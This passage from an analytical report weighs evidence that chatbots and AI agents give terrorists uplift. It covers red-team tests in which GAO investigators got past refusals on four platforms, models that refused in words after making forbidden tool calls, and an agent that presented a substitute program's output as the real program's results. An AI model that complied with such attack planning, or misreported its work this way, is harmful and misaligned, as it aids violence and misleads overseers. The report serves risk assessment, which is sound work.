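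The lists are also incomplete. Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test* that arrests and prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier and capture only the cases that reached a charge. A plotter whose chatbot helped him avoid attention might never appear on them.

*AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, distinguishes two possible effects of AI. It could make plotters more skilled, and it could make them harder to detect, either by giving them better advice on avoiding attention or by removing the need to ask other people for help. Asking other people is risky because any of them might be an informant or go to the police. Using a chatbot avoids that risk but creates another, because the company may keep a record and may notice what the plotter is asking. Which risk is greater depends on how well companies detect such conversations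 and what they do next. The known plots can't settle the question because they don't include any that went undetected.

In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic described an unusually ambitious case, in which a cell in northern Yemen was running three weapons programmes. Naharnet's *Anthropic says Yemen fighters used AI to seek guided weapons* (2026) reports that the cell used Claude to develop software that would otherwise have required a team of engineers. That claim implies considerable uplift, measured against skilled labour rather than a web search. But Anthropic had no evidence that the cell had fielded a working device, and SecurityWeek's *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026) reports that a test failed. The Iran-backed Houthi movement controls the territory, though location alone doesn't show who the users were. Writing software is closer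 to the work of an agent than the question-and-answer use in most of the plots, but Claude can do it as either a chatbot or an agent.

### How chatbots respond to people posing as attackers

Testers can choose their questions, repeat them and put them to many chatbots, whereas police can only find the conversations a suspect happened to have. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, ran such tests with the broadcaster CNN (The Star, *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks*, 2026). Tech Against Terrorism announced its own benchmark at the United Nations in July. The most official test is *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress.

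| Test | Tested | Set-up | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH and CNN, March 2026 | 10 chatbots | Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland | Eight chatbots assisted in more than half of their responses |
| Tech Against Terrorism, July 2026 | 27 models | Nearly 2,500 single questions, in English | About a third of responses gave usable help beyond an ordinary web search |
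| GAO, November 2026 | 4 platforms | Investigators kept prompting, with one run on each platform | All four produced a plan that GAO judged feasible, each in under 12 hours |

All of these tests measured what the models wrote or drew in response to a person, and none gave an agent an attack to carry out. Tech Against Terrorism explicitly left tool use out of the first version of its test, although some of the questions were about planning with agents and autonomous operations.

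Chatbots differed widely in the CCDH tests. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that two of them assisted in 97% and 100% of responses, while Claude discouraged violence 76% of the time. Companies presumably want their products to be most careful with teenagers' accounts, so these are poor results even if much of the information was easy to find elsewhere.

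### The government's covert test

In spring 2026, GAO's investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned each platform to one of two scenarios, an attack meant to cause mass casualties or one meant to cause economic harm. On every platform they encountered safeguards that refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but they overcame them every time. They then checked the resulting plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and concluded that the information was enough to plan and carry out an attack.

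The test showed that safeguards could fail on all four platforms, but it can't show how often they fail or how the platforms rank. ABC News reports that GAO ran the experiment once per platform and did not disclose which platform produced which result. Four failures in four attempts are compatible with a true failure rate as low as about 40%, even ignoring the differences between platforms and scenarios.

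GAO's investigators also had advantages that an ordinary plotter may lack. They could keep trying after an account was suspended without worrying about the police, and they had experts who could judge the answers. Someone without that expertise might follow a seriously flawed plan or abandon one that would have worked. However, the investigators used common techniques and needed less than half a day, so the task did not require rare skill or unusual patience.

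### What "a third" counts in the Tech Against Terrorism benchmark

According to Tech Against Terrorism's announcement, around a third of the benchmark responses from all 27 models gave a would-be attacker usable help. Other accounts describe the figure as a share of models instead. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) says that about a third of chatbots might help extremists, and ICCT also refers to a third of the models.

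The difference matters because a model can give a dangerous answer to one question and refuse the next. Hadley, who directs the benchmark, reports that 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive material that went beyond what was publicly available online, and that nine gave technically accurate operational content. Nine of 27 is also a third, but it measures the share of models rather than the share of answers.

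The models fully refused 57% of the requests. In another 15% of cases, they began with a refusal but then supplied the content, much like the agents in Cartagena and Teixeira's study that refused in words after making a forbidden tool call. Only about 33% of the responses gave usable help, so roughly a quarter of the 43% that weren't full refusals were no more useful than a web search.

Third parties had removed the safeguards from two of the models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If each model answered the same number of questions, these two contributed at most about seven of the 33 percentage points in the overall result, and the other 25 models still gave usable help in roughly 28% of their responses.

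However, the average counts a little-used model as much as a famous chatbot, so it differs from an average over users. The sample contained 23 open-weight models and four closed ones, which companies run on their own computers. Claude and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese MiniMax close behind. Hadley concludes that the division between open and closed models doesn't explain the results. With so few closed models, though, the comparison is rough, and an open-weight model's safe ranking applies only while its safeguards remain in place.

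The models' refusals also varied with the subject and wording of requests. They refused about 80% of requests about one well-known category of weapon but only about a third of those about some others, and compliance with the same technical request ranged from 17% to 42% depending on the wording. Hadley infers that developers have built safeguards around the questions they expected. This is reasonable, since refusals based on the danger of the information itself should not vary so much.

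Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a lower bound because each model got one question and no follow-up, and because the test covered only 26 of about 150 types of misuse. The first reason is persuasive, since Claude ranked among the safest models on single questions, yet GAO obtained a feasible plan from it over a longer exchange. The second is weaker because the safeguards might handle the untested types better or worse. Tech Against Terrorism paid for the benchmark itself, but it hopes to work with developers on testing and so has an interest in showing that such testing is needed.

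A later round of results, from October 2026, counts failing models rather than bad answers. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five models failed the organisation's safety test, and McElroy (2026), in *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks*, also covers the findings. The change from one third to three fifths does not show that models got worse. A model fails when its answers cross whatever threshold the testers set, so the share of failing models could be much higher than the share of bad answers.

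### Whether the answers add anything to a web search

GAO acknowledges that much of the information in these tests was already public. It says the danger is speed, because the platforms combined the information into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Saving that much labour would be real uplift, but "weeks or months" is an estimate, because GAO didn't have a second team do the same work with a search engine.

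Tech Against Terrorism made the most direct comparison between chatbot answers and web search. For each prompt, its testers had software run equivalent searches and gather what a competent person could find in a similar time. This software was the only agent in the exercise. The testers then graded how far the model's answer went beyond the search results. This approach is much better than assuming that any answer to a dangerous question is harmful, and it means that the claim of uplift in about a third of responses reflects more than how often the models failed to refuse.

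It still compares one text with another, and a better text may not help someone who can't follow it, lacks the materials or loses his nerve. Neither these tests nor the Boko Haram research was an uplift study, which would have compared what people managed to do.

Sceptics doubt that information is the main thing terrorists lack. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, accept that generative AI could improve research on attacks. But in Hadley's summary of their argument, it would make terrorism more efficient rather than transform it, and many of the predicted threats remain hypothetical. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* adds that familiar, low-tech methods accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Groups often prefer these methods because they are dependable, and few have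 elite scientists or engineers who could exploit more advanced ones.

Hadley agrees with nearly all of this but objects to treating uplift as a single decisive fact that turns a harmless person into a dangerous one. In a long exchange, a chatbot might correct a misunderstanding, remove a doubt or make the user feel that somebody takes the project seriously. These contributions could add up to considerable help even if each is small. He also argues that an open-weight model without safeguards fits terrorists' preference for cheap, simple and adaptable tools rather well.

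The Boko Haram interviews offer some support to both sides. The group used AI to do familiar things somewhat better, as the sceptics would expect. But it also paid for subscriptions and assigned people to the work, which would be odd if a search engine had served just as well. This suggests that the group thought the help was valuable, although organisations sometimes spend money on technology that does little for them. So far, the evidence that chatbots save some attackers time and effort is much stronger than the evidence that they give attackers abilities they could not otherwise have had.

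### Chatbots and radicalisation

The argument about cumulative encouragement is partly about radicalisation, for which there is even less evidence. GAO could check operational answers for accuracy, but it is harder to establish that a chatbot changed someone's beliefs, because such a change happens over months and has many possible causes, including friends, videos, online forums and events in the person's life. A chatbot's effect should be compared with those influences rather than with a web search.

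Concern about the "terrorist chatbot" became prominent in Britain after a warning from Jonathan Hall, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation. An analysis from GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, questions the evidence behind it. The analysis argues that the scenario is worth examining because Hall's warning attracted so much attention that it might shape policy. A plausible mechanism and a few striking conversations aren't enough to establish how often chatbots change anyone's mind about violence.

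According to research cited by ICCT, features of chatbots tend to reinforce radicalisation rather than reduce it. Engadget reports that in the CCDH test, the companion service Character.AI actively encouraged violence in seven instances, which goes further than answering a factual question. But the user was a researcher, so the test can't show how a real teenager would have reacted.

Hadley would give more weight to individuals who radicalise themselves than to organised groups. He notes that youth radicalisation in the West was already a serious problem without AI, and that much of it happens on social media and messaging apps. This makes a chatbot's own effect hard to isolate. A person who already holds extreme views may seek out a chatbot that agrees, in which case the conversations are as much a symptom of those views as a cause. The conversations could also deepen views that would otherwise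 have faded.

Researchers are developing better tests. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a benchmark that simulates a vulnerable user, holds a whole conversation with a chatbot and scores the replies against a rubric. The simulated user's messages are based on research into real extremist material, and experts check that they are realistic. The benchmark should show whether a chatbot challenges, ignores or encourages violent ideas over several turns. It won't show what happens to people after such conversations, because that would require following real users over time.

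### The companies' replies

The companies behind these chatbots have mostly responded that they prohibit such use and have improved their safeguards. After the CCDH test, Meta told CNN that it had taken steps to fix the problem, and Google and OpenAI pointed to newer models. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Grok's developer told GAO that they continually test their systems and use several layers of protection, and all four said they had made improvements since the spring. Kevin Walsh, a GAO director, acknowledged those assurances but told reporters that the technology "can be dangerous" in its current state.

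The companies' objection about timing is fair, because most published tests used models that have since been updated or replaced, and a safeguard that failed in April may work in December. But they could raise the same objection after any test, whether or not their safeguards had improved. The simplest way to check would be to repeat GAO's exercise on the current models, with several runs on each platform.

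In the Washington Examiner, OpenAI and Anthropic also responded to the Boko Haram study. OpenAI said its systems are designed to refuse requests for help with weapons or violence, and that it can disable accounts, block related ones and work with law enforcement. Anthropic described automated safeguards, investigators who look for threats, and partnerships with outside groups. Its spokesperson said, "No single company can counter these threats alone." Juelich similarly argued that strong safeguards at one company do little for society if other companies don't care about safety.

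In the replies the Examiner printed, neither company said whether it had found any accounts belonging to the AI units. Records from such accounts could help check the interviewees' memories by showing what the units asked, how often the chatbots refused and whether the answers were correct. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the paper that the relevant information is scattered among companies, intelligence agencies and independent researchers. She has proposed a centre where government officials and company representatives with security clearance could combine it.

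## Could agents change what terrorist groups can do?

Boko Haram's AI units took questions from fighters, put them to a chatbot and passed on the answers. An agent could do some of that work by itself and also act on the answers. Researchers disagree about whether this would make terrorist groups more dangerous. They have little direct evidence, because nearly all documented cases involve people using chatbots.

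It therefore matters whether a claim about terrorists and agents is an observation, an inference or a forecast. Researchers have observed Islamic State supporters making propaganda videos with AI. The claim that an agent could post such videos from hundreds of accounts is an inference from what other people already do with automated accounts. The claim that the group will use an agent this way within a year is a forecast, which could be wrong even if the inference is right.

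### Reasons for concern

*Next-Generation Terrorism* (d'Amato, Boira-Lopez and colleagues, 2025) examines how people could misuse agents. The researchers, writing for NCITE, a US counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska Omaha, judged in December 2025 that such misuse was still rare. To look further ahead, they combined a few case studies with examples of how terrorists had adopted earlier technologies.

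Terrorists have often made good use of tools others invented, such as social media and small drones, so it is reasonable to expect some of them to try agents. But these examples leave out the technologies terrorists ignored. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, note that earlier warnings about virtual reality did not account for how the Islamic State actually adopts technology. Analysts have discussed terrorist attacks with self-driving cars for years, and none has happened.

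Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism has warned about agents since at least July 2025, when he told CTC Sentinel (2025), a journal published at the US Military Academy, that they were "one big threat down the line". He expected that somebody would soon be able to run tens of thousands of social media accounts automatically. In the same interview he said that terrorists' use of the internet had hardly changed, and that content tailored to individuals made up 0.01% of their activity. He didn't explain the figure, and may have meant only that the share was very small.

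A year later, Hadley went further in *Guardrails Under Test*, writing that a handful of committed people could now build capabilities that had until recently required an intelligence service, and that small violent groups could for the first time challenge much larger organisations, including states. He describes this as already true but gives no example of a group that has done it. Small armed groups have fought states for centuries, so he can't mean "for the first time" literally.

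Kenneth Yeo, a researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, accepts in *When AI Agents Recruit* (2026) that cyberattacks are the most obvious danger, but he thinks defenders have noticed it and are responding. He considers it more insidious that an agent could find people vulnerable to radicalisation, approach them under an invented identity and cultivate them over time.

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone badly wrong and ask which decisions led to it. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, examines such decisions by AI developers, distributors and governments. Juelich, who interviewed the former Boko Haram members, is one of its authors. The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack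 involving AI may occur.

Co-author Stephen Casper told the Harvard Gazette that he defines a major event as one that kills or seriously hurts more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage (Pazzanese, 2026, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*). He expects the attacker in such an event to have used either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. His expectation applies to both agents and chatbots.

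Casper's expectation would be wrong only if the attacker used a closed model with good safeguards, and after an attack many people would be inclined to call the safeguards poor. It can be tested only if somebody decides in advance what "poor" means. The threshold for a major event also excludes most terrorism. If an agent helped a group recruit a hundred people, or plan an attack that killed ten, that would not count. So the Belfer Center could be right about rare disasters even if the sceptics are right about everything else.

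### Reasons for doubt

Three scholars at Coventry University wrote the sceptical article that Hadley answered. They examined what generative AI can do for terrorists, how easily terrorists can get it and what effect it has. The tools are easy to get in most places, and they make propaganda and research more efficient. But the scholars found little evidence that these gains had changed the threat. They observe that terrorists who innovate usually find new uses for ordinary objects rather than working at the frontier of knowledge.

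Broekaert and Clarke reach a similar view of the Islamic State by following its supporters online. Supporters tend to experiment with new technology first, and official outlets approve it later if it works. Supporters began making propaganda images with AI in about 2023. When one supporter circulated an AI-generated news bulletin in 2024, others debated whether their religion permitted it, and later videos blurred the artificial newsreader's face.

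In June 2025, the magazine of the Islamic State's affiliate in Afghanistan and Pakistan published the first guidance on AI from an official branch. It declared using AI a personal religious duty, then withdrew the declaration as a mistake. Broekaert and Clarke found the guidance technically shallow. One suggestion was to ask a chatbot for business ideas, such as a modest fashion label. The guidance didn't discuss using AI to plan or carry out attacks.

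Supporters were more ambitious, and on the movement's main chat server some discussed using AI for attacks, but they mostly exchanged ideas rather than results. Private channels may contain more. If the usual pattern holds, the first sign that the Islamic State is adopting agents would be supporters showing one another something that works, well before any leader mentions it.

In July 2026, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian explained this caution in their brief for CSIS, a think tank in Washington. A company loses money when an experiment fails, but a terrorist group may expose its members, lose a hiding place or alienate its supporters. Groups therefore prefer methods they know will work. Byman and Subrahmanian expect the effect of AI to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary" and think extremists will use it as it becomes part of everyday software.

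### How each side answers the other

Hadley accepts that terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt, but he thinks AI is becoming such a tool. Agents strengthen his argument because they take instructions in ordinary language and do much of the technical work, which leaves a group with less to learn. They don't make failure any less dangerous, though, so a group that avoids untested methods because a mistake could expose it has the same reason to avoid an agent that makes mistakes.

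Slow adoption can also lead analysts to underestimate a threat. Broekaert and Clarke, who are sceptical of alarm, point out that jihadists started on the internet with static websites and now depend on it for much of their recruitment. They quote the analyst Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, who admits that he and many colleagues dismissed early concerns about drones. Those analysts had pictured terrorists copying large American military aircraft, but groups adapted small commercial drones. Analysts might make the same mistake with AI agents if they picture terrorists copying a spy agency's systems.

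The sceptics reply that imagining threats can also do harm. The Coventry scholars recall that fear of terrorists obtaining weapons of mass destruction was a major part of the case for invading Iraq in 2003. Money and attention spent on an imagined threat also can't go towards a real one. Hadley makes almost the same complaint about research on AI escaping human control, which he thinks draws funds away from harms that are already happening. But people can make this argument against any threat they consider hypothetical, so it can't be used to determine which threats are hypothetical.

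A better reply is that the authorities get agents too. Hadley told CTC Sentinel that AI already let his team of five to ten people do the work of 50 to 100. He thought an agentic system might replace 400 analysts within a few years if someone could describe their work clearly enough to delegate it. The same condition applies to terrorists, who could easily describe how to post a video to a list of accounts but not how to decide whether to trust a stranger.

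Neither side has evidence on whether agents would change what terrorist groups can do. The sceptics have mostly observed terrorists using chatbots and similar tools for text and images. The best evidence of what agents can do comes from their use by criminals and spies, and from laboratory tests. Whether terrorists would get similar results depends on what limits them now, which differs between activities.

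| Activity | Observed | Inferred | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Supporters make and translate propaganda with AI. Simple bots direct people to Islamic State material. | An agent could keep up personal conversations with many possible recruits. | Broekaert and Clarke think it "highly likely" that AI will enable large networks of propaganda accounts. |
| Fundraising | Criminals use AI in fraud. CSIS and Broekaert and Clarke give no case of an agent raising money for terrorists. | An agent could run appeals and answer the people who respond. | Both expect AI to help terrorists with fraud or minor cybercrime. |
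| Cyberattack | Criminals and spies have used agents in intrusions. Terrorists have mostly defaced websites and copied data. | A group with few skilled hackers could attempt more serious intrusions. | Yeo thinks agents could give terrorist groups offensive skills they have lacked. |
| Physical attack | Plotters have consulted chatbots. | An agent could do research and keep a plan up to date. | CSIS expects low-level attackers to become modestly more competent. |

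### Recruitment

Personal recruitment takes a lot of work. Yeo's example is Muhammad Wanndy Mohamed Jedi, a Malaysian who went to Syria and became one of the Islamic State's most influential recruiters in Southeast Asia in 2015 and 2016. He gathered followers on Facebook and Telegram with an informal manner and a claim to religious authority. An agent could hold thousands of conversations, far more than one person can.

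The romance-fraud experiment by Gressel and colleagues makes this inference fairly plausible. Their agent won strangers' trust within a week and persuaded more of them to install an app than a person did. However, joining a violent movement is a much bigger step than installing an app, and a fraudster needs a victim's trust only until the payment. Wanndy's appeal also presumably came partly from having gone to Syria himself, which an agent could only falsely claim to have done.

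Yeo finds no evidence so far that terrorist groups have organised the use of chatbots to radicalise people. Two teenagers whom Singapore detained in 2024 had talked extensively with chatbots, but the chatbots reinforced beliefs they already held. CSIS cites a report that a group affiliated with al-Qaeda offered a guide to radicalising people with chatbots. The report suggests that the group intended to organise such use, but it isn't evidence that anyone followed the guide or that it worked.

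The Islamic State has long used simpler automation. Bots on Telegram, most of them following fixed rules, have promoted its content and connected people with the movement, which reduced the risk to its own members. An agent would be a more capable version of these bots, so the group is more likely to adopt it than a wholly new method.

Yeo writes that a lone actor's use of such a recruiting agent is "no longer merely a theoretical possibility", but he also says it won't be technically feasible until agents can make a credible first contact and run accounts under false identities. His argument is therefore best read as a forecast. Because such recruiting depends on first contact, he proposes banning agents from contacting people first. He concedes that agents may not fundamentally change how people become radicalised, and expects the main difference to be scale.

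The more people an agent contacts, the more likely it is that someone will report it. Suppose an agent writes to 100,000 people, one in 10,000 becomes a supporter, and one in 100 reports the message. These invented rates give the group ten supporters and the platform a thousand reports. Ten committed supporters could matter a great deal to a violent group, even though a company would call the same campaign a failure. Broekaert and Clarke make this point about propaganda, which could have lethal consequences even if it wins only a handful of new supporters.

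The group would then have to find out whether the ten are genuine, since some might be undercover officers or journalists. Recruiters have often used in-person meetings to secure the commitment of people they first reached online, and those meetings also let recruiters judge them. An agent could ease the shortage of labour early in recruitment but leave the group with more strangers to check.

Automation could also repel people. The Coventry scholars expect movements that value religious authority to be reluctant to let an algorithm speak for them, and the debate among Islamic State supporters about the artificial newsreader supports this. A recruiting agent could hide what it is, but followers who later discovered that their mentor was a program might feel deceived.

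### Fundraising

Byman and Subrahmanian observe that many extremist organisations need money more urgently than exotic weapons. They use it to support members, buy equipment and keep communications running. AI can make false identities, fake charities and humanitarian appeals more convincing, and an agent could also answer donors or victims for weeks. As in the conference fraud, the agent would mostly ease a shortage of labour.

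A terrorist group that used agents to make money would face many competitors. Hughes and colleagues found that people who automated the same schemes each earned less as more people joined in. CSIS considers terrorist groups generally less capable than criminals who care only about profit, because they often lack specialists and discipline. If everyone can rent similar agents, specialist criminals will probably still earn more than terrorist groups.

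Moving the money remains difficult. Broekaert and Clarke report that some Islamic State branches use cryptocurrency, but that couriers and hawala, a system of transfers through trusted brokers, have persisted. Hawala depends on personal relationships, which an agent can't easily supply. An agent could still handle the records and messages around a transfer, though investigators might find those records.

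Fraud victims also complain to banks and the police. Ordinary criminals accept that risk, but for a group trying to stay hidden, a fraud investigation could expose a planned attack. The gain might therefore be greatest for a group that controls territory and has less to fear from the police, or for a small plot that needs only a modest sum once.

### Cyberattack

Jihadist groups have tried to build hacking teams, with little success. The Islamic State's United Cyber Caliphate, active in 2016 and 2017, mostly defaced websites and copied data. Yeo cites a 2017 assessment that found no known terrorist attack that had caused physical destruction by cyber means, and he thinks this is still largely true.

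He attributes the poor record partly to a shortage of technical expertise. If he is right, that record is a less reliable guide to future cyberattacks than to the other three activities, because agents ease this shortage. Agents completed whole simulated intrusions in the UK institute's tests, and in real cases they did most of the work for criminals and spies. There is no comparable evidence for the other three activities.

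But terrorist groups may have lacked interest in hacking as well as skill. Criminals have sold hacking services for years, so a group with money could have hired some of the expertise it lacked. Terrorists may have decided that a bomb or a gun spreads more fear than a computer failure, which victims might take for an accident. If so, making hacking easier would change less than the tests suggest. The Islamic State tried to form a hacking team, which shows some interest, but this is too little evidence to tell how much each factor mattered.

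After an agent broke into a system, the group would also have to work out how to use the access. Stolen data is useful to spies, who want information, and to criminals, who want money, but a terrorist group usually wants a visible effect. The data could help it raise money or intimidate people. Causing serious physical damage might require knowledge of the particular equipment, and safety systems or staff might prevent it. The institute's tests of industrial equipment don't establish how much agents can help cause such damage.

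Defenders are using AI to find and repair weaknesses, and Yeo expects this to limit what unskilled attackers can do. Small organisations will benefit less because they repair their systems slowly. Terrorists who want publicity rather than a particular victim could choose the weakest target. Disruptive attacks on poorly defended organisations are therefore more plausible than the destruction of a well-protected one.

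### Physical attack

An agent can research, schedule, translate and keep track of a plan, but it can't supply a trustworthy accomplice, obtain materials unnoticed or keep an attacker calm. CSIS notes that many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience or poor logistics, and concludes that AI will improve planning without replacing organisation. The physical work of an attack also limits how much time an agent can save.

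However, planning could become less visible. Broekaert and Clarke draw on Jacob Shapiro's book *The Terrorists' Dilemma*, which describes the trade-off terrorist groups face between efficiency and secrecy. Members have to communicate to plan, but each message gives the authorities another chance to find them, and time spent staying hidden leaves less time for planning. A chatbot could reduce the need to communicate by answering members' questions. An agent might reduce it further by keeping track of tasks that several people would otherwise have to discuss.

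The same agent could make a plot harder to discover, but it would also keep a record of the whole plan, which could be much better evidence than a few messages. If the agent runs on a company's computers, the company may notice what the agent is doing. If it runs on a private machine, investigators who seize the machine may find everything in one place.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), a study of how wars between smaller powers could affect AI risks, assesses AI-assisted planning and AI-enabled coordination separately. It breaks the expected harm of catastrophic terrorism into how often people attempt attacks, how often they succeed and how severe the results are. It rates AI-assisted planning as "likely or probable" to increase two of the three, with moderate confidence. For AI-enabled coordination, it gives only a "realistic possibility" of an increase in each, with low confidence.

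Small increases in all three would multiply. If each rose by a tenth, the expected harm would rise by about a third (1.1³ ≈ 1.33). This supports Broekaert and Clarke's view that modest efficiencies can add up. But the study is least certain about coordination, which is closest to what distinguishes an agent from a chatbot.

Agents that control machines could take over some of the physical work. Broekaert and Clarke report possible signs that an al-Qaeda affiliate in the Sahel has used AI to improve its drones, but they want more evidence before drawing a conclusion. They also found no clear evidence that the Islamic State has used AI-controlled weapons in attacks. Even where such systems work, terrorists may find simpler devices more efficient.

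Biological and chemical attacks require laboratory experience that instructions can't fully convey. CSIS adds that most groups have shown limited interest in them, partly because they don't want to kill their own supporters. The exceptions are cults and individuals who want mass death for its own sake. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should take conventional attacks about as seriously as attacks with mass-casualty weapons. That fits the record of terrorist attacks, although a rare catastrophe could do more harm than many smaller attacks.

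### Lone actors, organised groups and state-backed groups

Lone actors have the most to gain relative to their low starting point, because they have no specialists or colleagues to share the work. An agent can do some of that work without another person learning of the plan. It could let one person run a propaganda outlet or contact many possible recruits, which used to take a group. Lone actors would still face physical limits and the danger of acting on the agent's mistakes with nobody to catch them. CSIS's forecast of a modest rise in competence seems reasonable for violence, but the change could be larger for propaganda and recruitment.

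Organised groups often have people to spare but few whom they can trust with technical work. Broekaert and Clarke describe how the quality of the Islamic State's weapons fell towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its engineers had been killed. An agent might make up for part of such a loss by preserving and applying the knowledge that engineers can write down, but the group would still lose the judgement they had gained through practice.

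Vanda Felbab-Brown, an expert on armed groups, expects AI and 3D printing to free groups from long supply chains and give them "far longer reach with much less manpower" (quoted in WaterISAC's *CTC Sentinel*, 2026). Much of that depends on manufacturing rather than on agents. A group that needs fewer members also has fewer possible informants, but it loses more when the police arrest one of them. Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026) reports that analysts consider the global jihadist movement fractured and no longer able to mount operations as sophisticated as those of September 2001. Software could help scattered members coordinate, but it wouldn't settle the rivalries that divide them.

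State-backed groups are probably the most capable and have the least need for agents. Their sponsors can already provide money, training, intelligence and a safe place to work, so agents may add little. But a sponsor could provide software instead of sending advisers, and Byman and Subrahmanian think AI could make state support easier to deny. They name Iran as a state with both the cyber skills and the allied groups to use AI this way.

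Sponsors also have reasons to hold back. They generally want attacks they can control and deny, and a group with a capable agent might do something its sponsor never intended. Byman and Subrahmanian therefore expect states to concentrate on influence, cyber disruption and limited support rather than mass-casualty attacks. This restraint depends on the sponsor fearing retaliation, and so on whether the victim can tell who was responsible.

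Hadley worries that this is becoming harder. He says hostile states already encourage terrorist acts and create fake networks of terrorist content, so investigators may struggle to tell a state posing as a terrorist group from a terrorist group backed by a state. If agents make such networks cheaper to run, a government could find thousands of accounts praising an attack without knowing whether they belong to a movement, a foreign intelligence service or one person.

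## Why are agent misuse and chatbot content assessed separately?

A person planning a fraud or an attack could ask a chatbot for advice and then set an agent to work on the plan. Developers usually test a model's behaviour in these two situations separately, with different scenarios and scores. They also run separate tests for the most dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. This division has practical reasons, but it means that some harmful projects are not fully covered by any one test.

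### Messages and trajectories

Testers can judge a chatbot by reading its replies, but to judge an agent they need to see every step it took. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, has separate tests for difficult conversations and for agents. The agent tests judge the actions a model takes as well as its final response. They include ChatGPT conversations in which the model can operate outside services the user has connected, even though these look like ordinary chats to the user.

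Chatbot and agent assessments often use different measures too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, has one chapter on harmful requests and another on agents. In chat, Anthropic sends harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages and counts the replies that give no help. For its coding agent, it runs 61 malicious requests and 61 legitimate ones ten times each, and reports how often the model refuses the malicious requests and completes the legitimate ones.

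Anthropic also measures how much of a harmful project an agent can finish. In one capability test, the model runs an influence campaign over several weeks on simulated social media platforms, which ban accounts and limit how fast it can post. Anthropic uses versions of its models with less safety training for this test and scores each campaign out of 32.

| Model | Harmless replies in chat | Malicious coding requests refused | Malicious computer-use tasks refused | Voter-suppression campaign score |
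|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 94.7% | 90.3% | 85.7% | 29.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.3% | 83.6% | 93.8% | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 90.7% | 84.7% | 18.5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.1% | 90.7% | 85.7% | 24.0 |

Each column uses different requests, so the percentages can't be compared across a row, but the order of the models within each column is informative. Opus 5 refused the most computer-use tasks and the fewest coding requests. An average would hide this, although the gap in coding is only about four of the 61 requests. Mythos 5.1 had the lowest score in chat and the highest for running a campaign. The normal versions of these models refused to run any of the campaigns, so the last column shows what an agent might do if its refusals failed.

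### Who does the testing

The two kinds of assessment also need different expertise. Trust-and-safety teams, which enforce companies' rules on harmful content, were dealing with terrorists on social media long before language models became popular. Many work together through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body. GIFCT (2025) describes regular sessions in which they discussed current threats, good practice and ways to share information.

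People who evaluate severe risks are more likely to be biologists, security researchers or specialists in testing AI. For example, Anthropic's policy experts wrote the characters and tactics for its long chat tests, while outside security companies attacked the model's cyber safeguards and METR tested the model's ability to do AI research.

Because of this split, expertise on extremism is used mostly to test conversations. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in long conversations about violent extremism, where it did worse than Mythos 5. The newer model was slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when the user called the request an academic or historical exercise. The chapter on agents has no category for terrorism, though its computer-use tasks on spreading harmful content may include some extremist material.

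### OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and use data from connected accounts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covered harmful content, harmful tasks and severe risks in separate chapters. In the chapter on severe risks, OpenAI applied its Preparedness Framework, a policy for capabilities that could cause severe harm. It treated the agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to Fortune (2025), the agent was the first OpenAI product classified at that level.

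OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached this level. But its earlier models had been close, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model over the threshold. *Risky Business*, an assessment by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised this caution as an example for other developers.

The published tests suggest that the agent's better research mattered more to OpenAI's rating than its ability to act. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that the agent performed about as well as OpenAI's earlier model o3, except on tasks that required finding and combining many sources. The agent correctly answered four of ten hard questions of that kind, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3.

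Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with a version without safeguards. They rated its biological knowledge close to a specialist's but found it weaker on agentic tasks, such as operating design software. In one of SecureBio's tests, the agent couldn't run a design program, so it wrote a substitute and presented the substitute's results as the program's. Searching through many sources is also a multi-step skill, but here it produced information for a person to use, so the danger is largely a content risk.

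The following month, OpenAI also treated gpt-5-thinking, one of the models behind ordinary ChatGPT, as High in biology and chemistry, even though it lacked this agent's tools. By August 2026, OpenAI was treating its models for everyday chats as High in cybersecurity as well. The Preparedness Framework thus sorts models by the type and severity of harm they could enable, whether they run as chatbots or agents.

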